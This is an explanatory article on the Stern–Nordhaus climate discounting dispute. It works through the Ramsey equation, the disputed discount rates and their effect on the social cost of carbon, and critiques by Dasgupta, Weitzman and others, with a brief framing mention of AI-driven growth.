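# The Stern–Nordhaus Discounting Dispute and Arguments about AI-Driven Growth

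## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about?

The Stern–Nordhaus dispute is an argument among economists, most active from 2006 to 2008, over how much people should give up now to prevent climate damage that will fall mostly on people not yet born. Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank who then headed the UK Government Economic Service, called for large, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked for decades on models of the climate and the economy together, favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Both accepted that emissions warm the planet and that governments should price them. They differed mainly over the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of a future gain or loss of consumption to compare it with one today. The same rate is central to a newer question, whether faster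 growth from artificial intelligence would weaken the case for costly long-term investments such as climate mitigation.

Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced Stern's inquiry in July 2005, and the Treasury released the result on 30 October 2006, according to LSE's *What is the Stern Review*. Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would do harm equal to losing at least 5% of the world's consumption per person "now and forever", or 20% or more if a wider range of risks was counted. He estimated that holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide would cost about 1% of world output. In *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that largely supported Stern, Ackerman (2007) observed that most earlier economic analyses had recommended much smaller and slower emissions cuts.

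Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, attributed the Stern Review's break with earlier work to a "near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function". Nordhaus argued that assumptions consistent with actual interest rates and saving remove the case for extreme immediate action. They instead support a "climate-policy ramp", which starts with a low carbon price and small emissions cuts, followed by steadily steeper cuts.

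### A loss one century away

Lenders charge interest, so a sum of money today is worth more than the same sum next year, even without inflation. In Ackerman's example, a borrower who takes £100 at 3% interest owes £103 after a year, so at a discount rate of 3%, £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. The choice between a 1% and a 5% rate makes little difference over one year, but over a century it affects the result more than almost any other part of the calculation.

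The present value of a loss L that falls T years from now is L × e^(−rT), where r is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. A loss of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $247,000 at Stern's rate of 1.4% a year and about $4,100 at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%. The present value is about 60 times larger at Stern's rate (53 times if the discounting compounds once a year instead of continuously). Since the present value is the most it would be worth paying today to be sure of preventing the loss, a $50,000 policy certain to prevent it is clearly worth adopting at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's, even if the two agree about the climate.

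### The Ramsey equation

Both economists built their rates from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If δ is zero, a year of happiness in 2150 counts as much as one now. Nordhaus writes it as ρ and calls it the time discount rate, which makes it easy to confuse with r, the discount rate on consumption. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, a review of the literature that the Stern Review provoked, found the two often mixed up and pointed out that setting δ to zero does not make r zero. As long as consumption is rising, r stays positive.

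The second term discounts future consumption because future people will probably be richer. In this term, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. With η = 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. With η = 1, it is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so a 1% gain is equally valuable to rich and poor. With η = 2, the extra pound is worth a quarter as much to that person, and with η = 3, an eighth.

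If a person who consumes c values one more unit of consumption at c^(−η), that value shrinks at the rate ηg when c grows at the rate g. Pure time preference shrinks it further, at the rate δ. An extra unit of consumption t years from now is therefore worth e^(−(δ + ηg)t) of a unit today, so the discount rate r is δ + ηg. If consumption fell, ηg would be negative and, as Heal noted, r could drop below zero, so that a future loss would weigh more than the same loss now.

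### The two sets of inputs

Stern took δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%. Chapter 2 of the Review and its annex set out the ethical reasoning for δ and η. The only reason Stern accepted for discounting future welfare was the chance that humanity might not survive to enjoy it. At 0.1% a year, the welfare of people a century from now keeps about 90% of its full weight. The 1.4% is a summary figure. In chapter 6, Stern's team computed welfare along many simulated paths, and the discount rate varied with each path's growth.

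Nordhaus chose δ = 1.5% and η = 2 so that his discount rate would match observed returns on capital. With growth near 2%, these values gave r = 5.5%. The British Treasury, which had commissioned Stern's review, used a rate of 3.5%, below Nordhaus's but well above Stern's. Ackerman reported that the Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for judging public projects, derived this rate from δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%.

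| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1 million lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| *Green Book* | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $30,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

(The *Green Book* lowers its rate for the far future, which the table leaves out.)

The difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, though much of the public argument was about δ. The other 2.7 points come from ηg. Over a century, the difference in δ gives the distant loss about four times as much weight for Stern, and the difference in ηg multiplies that by about fifteen, which produces the factor of 60.

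### How 2.9% and 13.8% become 14.4% "now and forever"

In one of the gloomier of the Stern Review's main scenarios, mean losses from climate change reach 2.9% of output in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The headline figure for that scenario is 14.4%, higher than either. The Review's phrase "5% to 20% now and forever" is easy to misread as a claim that climate change was already reducing world consumption by 5%, or soon would.

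To make the conversion, Stern's team compared two hypothetical worlds. In one, climate change takes its projected course, with small losses at first and large ones later. In the other, there is no climate change, but everyone's consumption is permanently lower by a fixed percentage, starting today. The loss "now and forever" is the percentage that gives both worlds the same total discounted welfare. This measure is called the balanced growth equivalent.

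When η = 1, a 10% loss reduces welfare by the same amount in a rich society as in a poor one, so growth doesn't affect the weight on a percentage loss. That weight shrinks only at the rate δ, 0.1% a year, and takes almost 700 years to halve. Stern's team ran its projections to 2200 and assumed that consumption would then grow at a steady 1.3%, which makes the percentage losses of 2200 permanent. About 82% of the total welfare weight falls after 2200, so the 13.8% loss in that year contributes 11.3 percentage points. The two centuries before 2200 add less than one point, for a total near 12%. Two factors omitted from this calculation raise the figure to 14.4%. Population grows, which puts more weight on the later centuries. The team also averaged welfare over many runs with different random draws, and the worst runs, in which people end up poorest, lower the average by more than their share.

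As a result, Nordhaus calculated, more than half of the harm in the headline figure arises after the year 2800. The simple version of the sum gives a similar share, since some 45% of the welfare weight falls after 2800, and 45% of 13.8% is a little over half of 12%. On Nordhaus's inputs, harm in those centuries counts for almost nothing, because the weight on a percentage loss shrinks at 3.5% a year (the 5.5% discount rate less 2% growth).

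| Share of total weight on a percentage loss | Stern's inputs | Nordhaus's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2100 | 10% | 97% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 9% | 3% |
| 2200 to 2800 | 37% | 0.1% |
| After 2800 | 45% | practically zero |

Nordhaus illustrated the point with a hypothetical "wrinkle" in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, forever. Stern's inputs would justify giving up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption now to remove it, while Nordhaus's would justify about 0.003%. The result is uncomfortable for Stern, but much of the discomfort comes from assuming that the loss lasts forever, because a tiny loss that never ends adds up to a very large one for anyone who counts all generations almost equally. Nobody has evidence about the economy of 2800, and the constant percentage loss over the centuries after 2200 is assumed for ease of calculation.

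Stern's estimates range from 5% to 20% depending on what they include. The 5% estimate covers market losses and some risk of catastrophe. Adding a rough value for damage to health and the environment raises it to about 11%, and assuming a more sensitive climate raises it to more than 14%. The last step, to 20%, allows for the fact that poor countries will bear most of the harm. Ackerman, who was not a critic of the Review's direction, called this step speculation on Stern's part. All the estimates use the same discounting inputs, so changing those inputs would move the whole range.

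### Nordhaus's three runs

Nordhaus tested the importance of the inputs in DICE, his computer model of the world economy and climate. In DICE each period's output goes to consumption, to investment in ordinary capital, or to cutting emissions. Emissions warm the climate and warming reduces later output. The model searches for the path with the highest discounted welfare, and the carbon price along that path is a good summary of how strict the best policy is. Nordhaus ran it three times, with these prices for 2015:

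| Run | δ | η | r if growth is 2% | Price per ton of carbon | Price per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's inputs | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 | about $10 |
| Stern's inputs | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $360 | about $98 |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | $36 | about $10 |

The first two runs show that the discounting inputs alone can account for most of the disagreement. Nordhaus changed nothing about the climate, the damage or the cost of cutting emissions, yet the carbon price rose tenfold, from $35 to $360. The higher price is close to Stern's own estimate of the damage from one more ton, which Ackerman gives as $311 per ton of carbon. The $311 comes from a different model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is small compared with the rise from $35 to $360.

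The third run keeps Stern's near-zero δ, and so treats the welfare of all generations almost equally, yet the carbon price falls back to $36 because the higher η offsets the low δ. People in the model grow richer, and extra consumption is worth much less to the rich when η is 3, so the model's best path again has a high return on capital. The rates in the first and third runs are identical when growth is 1.4% a year and still close at 2%.

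The return on capital matters because cutting emissions competes with every other way of providing for the future. A dollar that earns 5.5% a year for a century grows to about $245. If the world can make such investments, a dollar spent on emissions cuts today has to prevent more than $245 of damage in 100 years to benefit future people more. At 1.4% it has to prevent only about $4. This is also the reasoning behind the ramp, in which the world builds up ordinary capital while returns are still high and shifts towards deep emissions cuts as the damage comes closer. δ affects the result only through its effect on this return, and a change in η can cancel that effect completely. In DICE the discount rate and the return on capital are equal by construction. Heal sets out the strict conditions under which they are equal outside a model: no external effects (greenhouse gas emissions are a very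 large one), no taxes that create a gap between returns, and perfect foresight.

Results from Stern's own team, using a different model, PAGE, support Nordhaus on the narrow point. Their base case, with a less sensitive climate than the 14.4% scenario, was a loss of 10.9% "now and forever". In the sensitivity tests that Ackerman tabulated, raising δ to 1.5% cut this to 3.3%, and raising η to 2 while leaving δ at 0.1% cut it to 3.4%. With growth of 1.3%, these changes give discount rates of 2.8% and 2.7% respectively, so two quite different ethical adjustments led to nearly the same rate and nearly the same damage.

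The same tests show that Stern's result depended on more than discounting. Fixing every uncertain quantity at its most likely value cut the loss to 3.3%, as large a fall as either change to the discounting produced. Making damage rise more steeply with temperature, as the cube of warming, raised it to 34.2%. Nordhaus's runs hold such assumptions constant, so they can show how much the discount rate matters within DICE, but not whether DICE estimates damage correctly.

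A higher discount rate doesn't make climate policy worthless either. At 3.3% or 3.4%, the damage in Stern's tests was still larger than the 1% cost of preventing most of it. Kenneth Arrow, a leading economic theorist, rejected Stern's discount rate but accepted his recommendation. Ackerman reports Arrow's calculation that, with η = 2 and the more sensitive climate, the benefits of Stern's programme exceed its costs for any δ below 8.5%, which is far above any value Nordhaus had proposed. But Arrow was comparing the whole programme with doing nothing, while Nordhaus was looking for the best possible path. Stern's programme can be much better than doing nothing and still be worse than a slower start.

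## Should the discount rate come from ethics or from markets?

Economists had split over this question ten years before the Stern Review. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace the usual names for the two sides, "prescriptive" and "descriptive", to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow, William Cline, Joseph Stiglitz and three co-authors wrote for the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Under the prescriptive approach, an analyst chooses δ and η by ethical argument and derives the discount rate from them. Under the descriptive approach, the analyst chooses δ and η to fit the returns people earn and the amounts they save. The six co-authors disagreed among themselves, and Arrow recalled that talking with the others had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement".

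Stern followed the prescriptive approach and Nordhaus the descriptive one. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, joined the argument within days of the Review's publication. He accepted Stern's δ but rejected his η, and he objected to both men's methods.

### The chance of extinction

Stern held that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. Ramsey, Arthur Pigou, Robert Solow and other economists held the same view. On this view, the only good reason to give future welfare less weight is that future people may never exist. Suppose humanity has a constant yearly chance δ of dying out from some cause unrelated to climate policy. The probability that anyone is alive in t years is then e^(−δt), and the expected welfare of that year is its welfare if humanity survives multiplied by this probability. Total expected welfare is therefore the same as if extinction were impossible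 and the analyst discounted welfare at δ. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, credits this result to the economist Menahem Yaari.

Stern later remarked that on this reading even 0.1% a year looked rather large, since it implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives a century. Nordhaus's 1.5% would imply only a 22% chance, and he never defended it on those grounds. As a plain preference for earlier people, a 1.5% rate halves the weight of a person's welfare for every 46 years later they are born.

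Some economists have defended such a preference. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn argued in 2007 that parents care more for their own children than for strangers, and nations more for citizens than for foreigners, so people may reasonably care less about more distant descendants. Dasgupta answers that this kind of partiality belongs to private life, and that an official deciding on behalf of everyone should not act on it. Tjalling Koopmans proved that any ranking of endless streams of welfare that meets a few plausible conditions must favour the present to some degree, which persuaded Arrow that δ should be positive. Neither argument justifies a δ as high as 1.5%, however, and Dasgupta points out that Koopmans's conditions put no lower limit on δ, so a value far below Stern's would satisfy them.

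### What else the money could do

Nordhaus's main reply is that mitigation competes with other investments, and it leaves aside the ethics of δ. His fiscal experiment applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In it, the world cuts emissions sharply early on, has less left to invest in ordinary capital, and leaves later generations poorer than a slower start would have. If so, even someone who cares as much about people in 2150 as about people today should oppose the early cuts.

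The argument works only if somebody makes the alternative investment and leaves it alone for a century. A generation that skips mitigation may consume more instead. The IPCC's 2014 report noted that no safe asset lasts as long as climate damage does, so nobody can lock in the return that the comparison assumes. Stern added that the proceeds might not buy back what the world had lost, because environmental goods become more expensive as they grow scarcer and some of the damage is irreversible.

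It is also unclear which return to use. Stern cited long-run yields of about 1.5% on inflation-linked government bonds in Britain and the United States, compared with 6% or 7% on shares. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, pointed out that safe bonds yield 1% to 2% while consumption per person grows at 1% to 2%, as δ = 0 and η = 1 would predict. By that measure, Stern's discount rate is a market rate. But with plausible values of η, the standard model can account for shares earning only about half a percentage point more than bonds, and historically they have earned about six points more. Economists call this discrepancy the equity premium puzzle. Quiggin, who was defending Stern, admitted that no single pair of δ and η fits both returns.

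Even if everyone agreed on the right return, r, it would not reveal δ, because one observed rate gives one equation with two unknowns, δ and η. At 2% growth, a return of 5.5% fits Nordhaus's δ = 1.5% and η = 2, but it fits δ = 3.5% and η = 1 equally well, or δ = 0 and η = 2.75. In 1994 Nordhaus used δ = 3% with η = 1. This ambiguity hardly matters for comparing investments, which requires only r, but it means that Nordhaus's 1.5% doesn't measure how much people care about their descendants.

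Dasgupta describes a way to account for competing investments without using the market return as the discount rate. The analyst discounts consumption with the Ramsey equation, but values each dollar a project takes from investment by the consumption that dollar would have produced. Suppose capital earns 4% and people reinvest a quarter of that, so the economy grows at 1%. An extra dollar of capital then provides 3 cents of consumption in the first year, growing by 1% a year thereafter. With δ = 0.1% and η = 2, the discount rate is 2.1% and this stream of consumption is worth $0.03/(0.021 − 0.01), or $2.73. With η = 1, the rate is 1.1% and the stream is worth $30.

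A person with Stern's values should strongly object to mitigation crowding out investment, since losing a dollar of investment is equivalent to losing $30 of consumption. Stern replied that carbon prices draw mainly on consumption, in which case this higher cost doesn't apply. This part of the disagreement is about the factual question of where the money for mitigation would come from.

### Who gets to choose

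Nordhaus also objected to Stern's team choosing the values at all. He likened the team to a world planner "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" and called its outlook Government House utilitarianism, the philosophers' term for rule by an enlightened elite whose subjects don't share its reasoning. Rates inferred from people's behavior would at least reflect the public's own choices.

Dasgupta called this "an interesting, democratic move", since people express values when they save, pay for their children's education and vote. The philosopher John Broome replied that democracy consists of debate, deliberation and voting, and that interest rates can't replace these. Dasgupta thought this sounded like a view from a university common room, because it implied that ordinary citizens never debate anything.

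Broome's conclusion is easier to defend than his tone. Interest rates reflect people's preferences in proportion to what they can lend or borrow, so the unborn have no influence on them and the poor have very little. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people who stand to benefit later would want a lower rate, while poor people who need money now would want a higher one. Stern's more basic objection was that a household saving for retirement is deciding how to spread its own consumption over its lifetime, which is a different question from what a society owes to later generations.

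Letting today's savers set the discount rate is therefore also an ethical choice. But Dasgupta conceded Nordhaus's point about authority. Although he could not justify a δ much above zero, he thought that a citizen who remained unpersuaded should also see the results calculated with her own δ.

### Paying 56% for a wrinkle

Nordhaus uses a hypothetical "wrinkle" to argue that Stern's inputs have absurd implications. The wrinkle reduces consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200, and Stern's inputs would justify giving up 56% of one year's consumption now to prevent it. The 56% can be derived from those inputs. When η = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so a 0.1% loss in one year lowers welfare by 0.001 units. The weight on such losses shrinks by 0.1% a year, so an endless run of them starting today would lower welfare by 0.001/0.001, or 1 unit. If they start in 2200 instead, the total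 is about 0.82. Giving up a share x of this year's consumption lowers welfare by −ln(1 − x), which equals 0.82 when x is 56%.

If the wrinkle lasted only from 2200 to 2300, the same calculation would justify giving up about 7.5% of one year's consumption to prevent a hundred small annual losses that add up to 10% of a year's consumption. That sacrifice no longer looks outlandish if 1% of a poor society's consumption matters as much as 1% of a rich one's. At Stern's growth rate, people in 2200 would be more than ten times as rich as people now. The example still looks strange because the poor would be giving up consumption to spare the rich a trivial loss, which is a result of the choice of η.

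### Dasgupta and the 97.5% saving rate

In *Accounting for well-being*, a November 2006 comment on the Review, Dasgupta had "little problem" with δ = 0.1% but found η = 1 "deeply unsatisfactory". He thought Stern was strict about treating generations equally regardless of when they lived, but nearly indifferent to later generations being much better off.

To show what η = 1 implies, Dasgupta used a very simple economy. Capital earns 4% a year however much of it there is, and there is no technical progress. The best plan saves up to the point where the discount rate equals this return, because at any lower discount rate a little more saving would raise total welfare. If r is the return, then r = δ + ηg, and consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. For a capital stock K to grow at that rate, people must save gK a year out of an output of rK. The share of output they save is

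s = g/r = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With r = 4%, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, the saving rate is 3.9/4, or 97.5% of output. The United Kingdom was then saving about 15%. Dasgupta rejected the result as absurd because people in the model would have to impoverish themselves for descendants far richer than they are.

| η | Saving with Stern's δ (0.1%) | Saving with Nordhaus's δ (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 62.5% |
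| 2 | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |

A higher δ would not make η = 1 plausible in this economy either, because people would still save more than 60% of output. Dasgupta found the lower saving rates in the Stern column far more acceptable and proposed an η of 2 to 3, possibly more.

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, replied that month that the example leaves out technical progress. Suppose progress adds 3% a year to output without anyone saving for it. Consumption on the best plan still grows at 3.9%, but saving has to supply only the remaining 0.9 points, so the saving rate is 0.9/4, or about 22%. A post on Econlib, an economics website, explained the argument to general readers and doubted that anyone could defend progress as fast as 3%. Slower progress would require more saving, and at 1.3%, the growth rate Stern assumed, the same calculation gives a saving rate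 of 65%.

A better answer is that capital has diminishing returns. In the growth model behind most climate economics, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, and technical progress sets the long-run rate of growth. If capital earns a share α of all output, the capital stock is α/r times output, and making it grow at rate g requires saving a share αg/r of output. Dasgupta's example gives g/r because it in effect sets α at 100%. With a capital share of 30%, growth of 1.3% and Stern's r of 1.4%, the saving rate is 28%. As long as r is higher than g, saving stays below 30% however low δ is. Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, used a fuller formula that includes population growth and depreciation, and the ceiling is the same.

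Smith then checked the result in DICE. With Stern's inputs, the optimal saving rate never exceeded 32% and was 26% by 2155, compared with 21% with Nordhaus's inputs. Stern's 2008 reply drew on his 1972 work with James Mirrlees. With δ = 0, η = 2, 3% technical progress and a capital share of 37.5%, the optimal saving rate was between 19% and 29%, compared with 50% in Dasgupta's kind of economy.

Quiggin disputed Dasgupta's premise that the world has an unlimited supply of riskless projects earning 4%. If it did, safe bonds would also yield 4%, but they yield less than half that. He is right about the bonds, but a lower return barely changes the savings rate that Dasgupta's formula gives, which is still 93% at a return of 1.5%.

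Dasgupta defended his model on the grounds that its "capital" includes skills, health, knowledge and ecosystems as well as machines. Once all of these are counted, he argued, all growth comes from some kind of investment, and none from technical progress that happens without it. He also thought that only a stark model shows what each ethical parameter does. Smith answers that this broad definition works only if no single component of capital has diminishing returns, which is hard to believe of machines and buildings. Smith is right on the narrow question. The 97.5% saving rate describes an economy in which returns never fall and all growth must come from saving, and Stern's values don't imply such a high rate in the models that economists actually use for climate policy.

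The case for a higher η doesn't depend on that example, though. DeLong agreed that the Review should have tested values from 1 to 5, and Stern later said that with hindsight he would have used 2. Smith found that even with η set to 2 for both men, Stern's lower δ still justifies faster emissions cuts. Higher saving explains only about one percentage point of the difference in the share of emissions to be cut. The rest arises because avoided damage is worth more when δ is low.

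### Values and forecasts

Dasgupta argued in a 2008 paper that the discount rate must be derived from both a view about fairness between generations and a forecast of consumption, and that it changes when the forecast changes. He therefore rejected the two camps' choice between treating the rate as a basic ethical commitment and taking it directly from markets. If δ = 0, η = 2 and growth is expected to fall gradually from 2% to zero, the discount rate should fall with it from 4% to zero, even if no one's values change.

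This counted against Nordhaus because private returns leave out the harm that emissions do. An investment in an energy-intensive industry can pay its owner well while its return to society is negative. Dasgupta still gave Nordhaus credit for consistency. He was harsher on Stern, and on Cline, who had reached similar conclusions in 1992 with δ = 0 and η = 1.5. Both had taken η from studies of consumer behaviour but relied on moral philosophers for δ, an approach Dasgupta called "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

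Stern agreed with more of this than the exchange suggests. By 2008 he too was arguing that the discount rate follows from ethical values and from the path the economy takes, and that it is a mistake to apply one rate, taken from today's path, to a choice between very different futures. The two approaches may also be less opposed than their names imply. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, distinguishes five approaches to discounting and argues that three of them are partly compatible.

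### What economists answer and governments use

For a study published in 2001, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked about 2,800 economists for the single best real discount rate for long-lived environmental projects. Of the 2,160 who replied, from 49 countries, 46 said zero, three gave a negative number, and the rest chose a positive rate. Weitzman had asked about r, not δ, and Stern's r is also positive, so the replies don't count against Stern. Dasgupta didn't answer, because he thought a constant rate over 300 years made sense only if consumption would grow at a constant rate for 300 years.

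US practice has been descriptive, at least in form. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, told agencies to use 3% for regulations that affect private consumption, based on the average real yield of ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous thirty years. In September 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists how to discount costs and benefits that fall on future generations. The group that wrote up the principles included Arrow, Portney, Weitzman and Richard Tol, one of Stern's critics. Average bond yields meanwhile fell to nearer 2%, and the Biden administration adopted a 2% rate.

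The discount rate had a large effect on the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more ton. According to the Cato Institute article, the official figure per ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term, and $51 in 2021, at a 3% discount rate. In 2023 it was $190, using a 2% rate and a new model. Most of that increase came from the lower rate, since the new model gives only $78 at 3%.

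The new model's builders had to set δ at 0.2% and η at 1.24 to fit a near-term rate of 2%. Their descriptive method, applied to bond yields, thus produced values close to Stern's, which Nordhaus had criticised as a planner's ethics. Nordhaus has more recently preferred a rate of 4.5%, starting from the same Treasury yields but allowing differently for risk. In the Cato paper, running the model with a range of values for δ and η from the literature gave a cost per ton of between $39 and $279.

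In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which directed federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations. The order called the measure illogical, politicised and poorly grounded in science. It also told agencies to keep any estimates they still made of the value of changes in emissions, including the discount rates used, consistent with the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance, the source of the 3% rate, until the Environmental Protection Agency issued new guidance.

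## How do growth, inequality aversion and uncertainty change the rate?

Growth raises the discount rate, but it usually raises the damage too. If climate change destroys a fixed share of output, a world ten times richer loses ten times as much. The damage then grows at the rate g while the weight on each dollar of it shrinks at the rate r, so its present value shrinks at r − g. Subtracting g from both sides of the Ramsey equation gives

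r − g = (η − 1)g + δ

Weitzman used this identity in a 2007 article with the same title as Nordhaus's, published in the same journal issue. When η = 1, the growth term disappears, as it did in the calculation behind Stern's headline figure. When η is above 1, faster growth reduces the weight given to future damage.

Weitzman asked whether the world should give up 1% of output now to avoid losing 5% of output a century later. The ratio of benefits to costs is 5 × e^(−100(r − g)). With Stern's inputs, r − g is 0.1% and the benefits are 4.5 times the costs. Weitzman roughly guessed that most economists would find δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2% reasonable. With those values, r − g is 4% and the benefits are about a tenth of the costs.

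He also thought Stern's damage figure was high, since most studies put the loss between 0% and 3%, and that the 1% cost was too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more. But a 3% loss and a 2% cost would still give a ratio of 1.4 with Stern's other inputs. Changing η affects the ratio more, as shown by the ratios below, which all use Stern's δ of 0.1% and the original 5% loss and 1% cost.

| η | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% |
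|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Weitzman accused Stern of "stacking the deck" by choosing η = 1, because no growth forecast could then change whether the policy passes. With η = 2, the policy passes at 1% growth but fails at 2%.

### Inequality and risk

The Ramsey equation uses η to weigh gains to poorer people now against gains to richer people later. The same η also implies how to weigh gains to rich and poor people alive today, and gains under good and bad luck. Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008), imagine moving a dollar from one person to another who is 100 times poorer. The dollar does the recipient 100 times as much good as it does the giver harm if η = 1, and 10,000 times as much if η = 2.

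Few governments act on such numbers. Sterner and Persson point out that most cost-benefit studies count a dollar equally whoever receives it, which amounts to setting η at zero. Economists then use a positive η for future generations, where it favours delay. If they used it consistently, they would also give extra weight to poor victims of climate change, such as people on the coast of Bangladesh. This would raise estimated damage by 25% to 50%, according to studies cited in the Stern Review. Weitzman found the Review inconsistent too, because its emphasis on the poor and on the risk of disaster both suggest a high η, yet its discount rate relies on a low one.

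Dasgupta pointed out in his 2006 comment that raising η doesn't always weaken the case for mitigation, because η also measures aversion to risk. A higher η could justify spending either more or less than Stern's 1% of output, depending on whether the risk of very bad outcomes outweighs the expected growth in consumption.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose there is a 95% chance that consumption per person grows at 1.3% a year for a century, making people 3.7 times richer, and a 5% chance that they end up half as rich as people are now. Leaving δ aside, an extra dollar for them is worth, on average, 36 cents today if η is 1. If η is 2, the figure falls to 27 cents because people will probably be richer. It rises to 42 cents if η is 3 and 81 cents if η is 4, as the small chance of poverty increasingly dominates the average. In Stern's model, growth had the stronger effect, at least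 over the range his team tested, since raising η from 1 to 2 cut the estimated loss by more than two-thirds.

### Averaging over possible rates

In his first argument from uncertainty, Weitzman supposes that 6% and Stern's 1.4% are equally likely to be the right discount rate. He showed that we should then average the discount factors, which are the present values of one future dollar at each rate, instead of averaging the rates themselves to get 3.7%.

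A loss of $1 million in a century has a present value of about $2,500 at 6% and $247,000 at 1.4%. The average is about $125,000, and the single rate that produces this value is 2.1%. The midpoint rate of 3.7% would give only $25,000. The higher rate makes the loss nearly worthless, so almost all of the average comes from the lower one. If each rate r_i has probability p_i, the effective rate for a payoff t years away is

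r(t) = −ln(Σ p_i e^(−r_i t)) / t

This rate starts at the ordinary average and falls towards the lowest rate anyone thinks possible. In the example, it is 3.4% over 10 years, 2.1% over 100 and 1.6% over 300. Someone who gives Stern only an even chance of being right should therefore use a rate much closer to his than to his critics'.

The argument treats disagreement about values as uncertainty about a fact, but ethical views may not have probabilities of being correct. A related method avoids this problem by averaging over people. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated δ and η for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated a social cost of carbon for each person. These costs averaged $30.5 per ton of carbon, or about $8 per ton of carbon dioxide. When they instead averaged everyone's preferences first and made a single calculation,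 they got $5.4 per ton of carbon, which is lower by a factor of 5.6.

Patient people account for most of the difference. The median person's preferences implied a cost of $7 per ton of carbon, and the average was higher than about 77% of respondents' figures. Whether averaging is a fair way to combine opinions is as much a political question as an economic one. The estimates of δ and η are also indirect. The survey asked about private choices involving short periods and small gambles, and Dong and colleagues converted the answers using a separate survey of about 200 economists. They could not test whether people who are patient about their own money are also patient about public policy.

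### Does mitigation pay off in good times or bad?

Investors accept a lower return on an asset that keeps its value in hard times than on one that pays mainly when everyone is already doing well. Weitzman applied this reasoning to mitigation, using historical returns of about 1% on safe Treasury bills and 7% on shares. The appropriate discount rate is 7% if the benefits of mitigation rise and fall with the economy, and 1% if they have no connection with it.

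Most climate models assume a close connection between climate damage and economic growth, because they calculate damage as a percentage of output. Weitzman thought this convenient formula was a historical accident that modellers had never seriously defended. Much of the harm will fall on what he called the "outdoor" parts of life, such as farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which depend little on the progress in computing or medicine that will drive much of the growth. He therefore tried a correlation of 0.5 and gave equal weight to the discount factors for 1% and 7%. This gives a rate of 1.7% over a century, close to Stern's, although Weitzman offered the 0.5 only as an illustration.

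The low result depends on the wide gap between the two returns, which is the equity premium puzzle again. If δ is 2% a year, η is 2, and growth averages 2% a year and varies by about two percentage points from year to year, the standard theory puts both returns at about 6%. The discount rate is then about 6% whatever the correlation. Weitzman calculated that matching the actual returns would require a δ of 151% a year and an η of 150. Nobody would use such values, so his calculation is as much a problem for the descriptive approach as the saving-rate objection is for Stern.

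In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) estimated the connection instead of assuming it. They ran a version of DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs, including technical progress, climate sensitivity and the damage from warming. Their beta is the percentage by which the benefits of mitigation rise when consumption is 1% higher, whereas Weitzman used the word for a correlation. Beta was close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away.

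In these runs, a more sensitive climate made people poorer and mitigation more valuable, so mitigation acted like insurance. Faster technical progress made people richer but also raised emissions, which increased the damage that mitigation could prevent. This second effect was stronger, so mitigation in the model was most valuable when people were already rich. This counts against Weitzman's low rate. Dietz and colleagues varied how closely damage followed income, but they still used DICE, where the largest uncertainty is how fast the economy grows.

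A high beta raises the discount rate without weakening the case for mitigation, because benefits that grow with the economy are also larger on average. Dietz and colleagues found that this second effect dominates. If damage grows at β times the growth rate of consumption, the weight on it shrinks at

r − βg = δ + (η − β)g

Weitzman's identity is the case where β = 1. If the damage is a fixed sum, β is zero and growth reduces its weight at the full rate ηg. If β equals η, growth has no effect on the weight. It is therefore hard to interpret a discount rate without knowing how the damage changes with income.

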